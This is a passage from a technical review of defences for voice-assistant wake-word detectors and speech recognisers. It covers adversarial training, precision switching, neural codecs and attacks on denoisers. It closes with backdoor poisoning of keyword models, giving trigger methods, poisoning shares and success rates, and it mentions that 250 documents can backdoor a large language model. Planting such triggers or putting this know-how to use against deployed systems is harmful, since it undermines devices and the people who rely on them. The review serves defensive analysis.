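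The real improvement may be smaller, because the test included 180 errors that had been used to build the memory. At 0.90, memory removed about 298 errors, and up to 180 of these could be from that group. The 54% reduction in the paper's abstract comes from a separate set of 180 cases, all of which the system without memory had got wrong, so random guessing would have reduced those errors by about 50%.

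The researchers report that the check adds a median delay of less than 60 milliseconds, but the language model in their tests has 14 billion parameters, while some of Amazon's published wake-word networks have about one million. The system stores no recordings or transcripts in its memory, and what it does store stays on the device. The check runs only after the assistant has recorded and transcribed the speech, so it can prevent an unwanted answer but not the recording itself.

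Users' reactions can also mislead the system. The researchers acknowledge that silence might mean the user was satisfied. They didn't test repeated attacks, but an attacker who played the same command twice could look like an owner repeating a wrongly blocked request.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most direct defence against computed sounds such as Li's music. During training, a program attacks each recording using the current network, then adjusts the network to give the right answer anyway. The network's weights w are chosen to solve

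min over w of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

The maximum goes inside the average here because the defender wants the network to withstand even an attacker who can tailor the sound δ to each recording x. If every attack takes ten steps, training needs about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

Adversarial training often makes a model worse on normal speech, as Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) note in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*. It also typically protects only against the kinds of perturbation used in training, according to *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026). In related work on detecting synthetic speech, training against worst-case filters halved the equal error rate under attack.

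*GraphemeAug* cites several studies that trained keyword models on adversarial examples, but describes the purpose of that training as separating similar-sounding phrases. Doing well at that task doesn't show that a detector can resist adversarial music. To test this, researchers would have to train a detector on such music and then generate new adversarial music against the retrained version.

### Varying the numerical precision

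Pizarro and colleagues protect a speech recogniser by randomly changing the precision of its calculations. Computers can store numbers in several formats that round them differently. For example, 1.23 becomes about 1.2305 in one 16-bit format and 1.2266 in another. These differences rarely affect how the recogniser handles normal speech, but they can disrupt an attack computed for one format.

The researchers switched at random between three formats, which prevented 12% to 66% of attacks from producing the exact sentence the attacker wanted, depending on the recogniser and the attack. One choice in three matches the format the attacker computed the sound for, so the defence can't stop much more than two thirds of plays. An attacker who plays the sound three times has a 70% chance of getting the matching format at least once.

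The defence barely affected normal accuracy for most recognisers, though the worst-affected one's word error rate rose from 2.9% to 3.8%. Its benefit for a wake-word detector is uncertain. The researchers counted an attack as failed if the transcript differed from the attacker's sentence, even if the transcript was still wrong, but a suppression attack needs only a wrong answer. Apple's first-stage detector also stores its weights in four bits, so it may not be able to switch between the larger formats.

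The researchers then adapted the attack to the defence by computing sounds that worked in all three formats at once, and every attack succeeded. Adding a check of the recogniser's uncertainty forced the attacker to use much louder noise, in one version almost as loud as the speech. People would notice such a sound, but the check still failed to distinguish it from normal speech. At that volume, an attacker who only wants to suppress a wake word might do just as well with ordinary noise.

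### Passing sound through a neural codec

A neural codec compresses speech into a short series of codes and rebuilds it from them. This can remove small perturbations. The codecs that Prescott and colleagues tested work in stages. In a simple example, the first stage can store only 0, 5 or 10, and the second can correct the result by −2, 0 or 2. The values 7.3 and 7.4 both become 5 + 2 = 7, so the difference of 0.1 disappears. Real codecs do this with long lists of numbers and up to 32 stages.

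In a test with 1,000 recordings, adversarial noise raised the word error rate of the Whisper speech recogniser from 5.3% to 38.5%. Random noise with the same maximum size had no effect. Passing the attacked recordings through the best codec tested lowered the error rate to 8.9%, while MP3 compression lowered it to 19.6%. On a second recogniser, MP3 compression raised the error rate above that caused by the attack alone.

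Those attacks did not account for the codec. Adapting them is difficult because the codec's output changes in jumps, which makes gradients hard to compute. One common workaround treats the codec as if it left the sound unchanged. The codecs looked even better against that attack, with Whisper's error rate staying at about 7% despite noise five times as strong. But when the researchers approximated the jumps with a smooth blend of nearby codes, the attack did much more damage and largely removed the advantage of the settings that had seemed best. A defence can therefore appear to withstand an adaptive attack only because the attack is weak.

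A codec also reduces sound quality, and it would have to process everything the microphones pick up. On a low-power chip, it could easily need more computation than the wake-word detector it protects. Neither this study nor the one on numerical precision tested a wake-word detector or played its attacks through a loudspeaker.

### When the noise filter is the target

Many voice systems use a neural network to remove background noise before recognition. This denoiser may not protect against adversarial noise, because it can be attacked itself. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues found in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) that quiet noise computed against a denoiser could make it output gibberish. The attack worked on all four open models tested, though less reliably on one, and it also worked on three of them in simulated rooms.

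Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers listened to results from three of the denoisers. They could transcribe the attacked speech fairly well before denoising but almost none of it afterwards. When asked to distinguish attacked recordings from the originals, they were right 59% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than guessing.

A denoiser could give an attacker another way to suppress a wake word. But the successful attacks relied on full knowledge of the denoiser and about an hour of computation for each recording. Noise computed on one denoiser failed on the others, and a single sound intended for many different sentences did only minor damage. Someone attacking a live wake word would also need a single sound that works on many utterances, but it would have to disrupt only one known word, which may be easier.

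The researchers also tried adding white noise to the attacked speech before denoising, but this helped only when the noise was strong enough to harm normal performance. They didn't let the attacker adapt to the added noise, and they didn't test any of this on wake words.

### Poisoned training data

Retraining a detector on outside recordings creates another risk. Someone who can add clips to the training data may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a chosen answer whenever a sound contains a certain trigger. The trigger could make the detector accept ordinary speech as the wake word or reject the real wake word. A DET curve measured on normal recordings wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because none of them would contain the trigger.

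In *Pmeta-TLA*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that recognise spoken keywords. Their trigger was a short stretch of a word in a different voice, and they gave the altered clips false labels. With 300 to 450 such clips per trigger in a public collection of 65,000 files, the attack worked 98% to 99.7% of the time. Retraining the models on clean recordings lowered the success rate, but it stayed above 45%. Filtering out high and low frequencies and adding background chatter barely reduced it.

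A vendor could catch false labels by having people listen to the clips. *DRL-CLBA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack by the same team that avoids this check. It leaves every label correct but subtly alters some clips so that the model's internal representation of them resembles that of clips with the trigger. Changing 0.8% of the training data gave average success rates of about 88% to 90% on three public keyword collections, and normal accuracy changed by no more than about 1.2 percentage points. The method worked almost as well on speaker-verification models, so poisoned data could also weaken the voice check that follows the wake-word detector.

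Both attacks assume that the attacker can alter the training data, and *Pmeta-TLA* also assumes control over the training itself. Neither targeted a commercial detector. To match the smallest share of poisoned clips in *Pmeta-TLA*, an attacker would have to alter about 1.8 million of *GraphemeAug*'s 390 million training examples. But success may not depend on the share. *DRL-CLBA* cites a study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a large language model.
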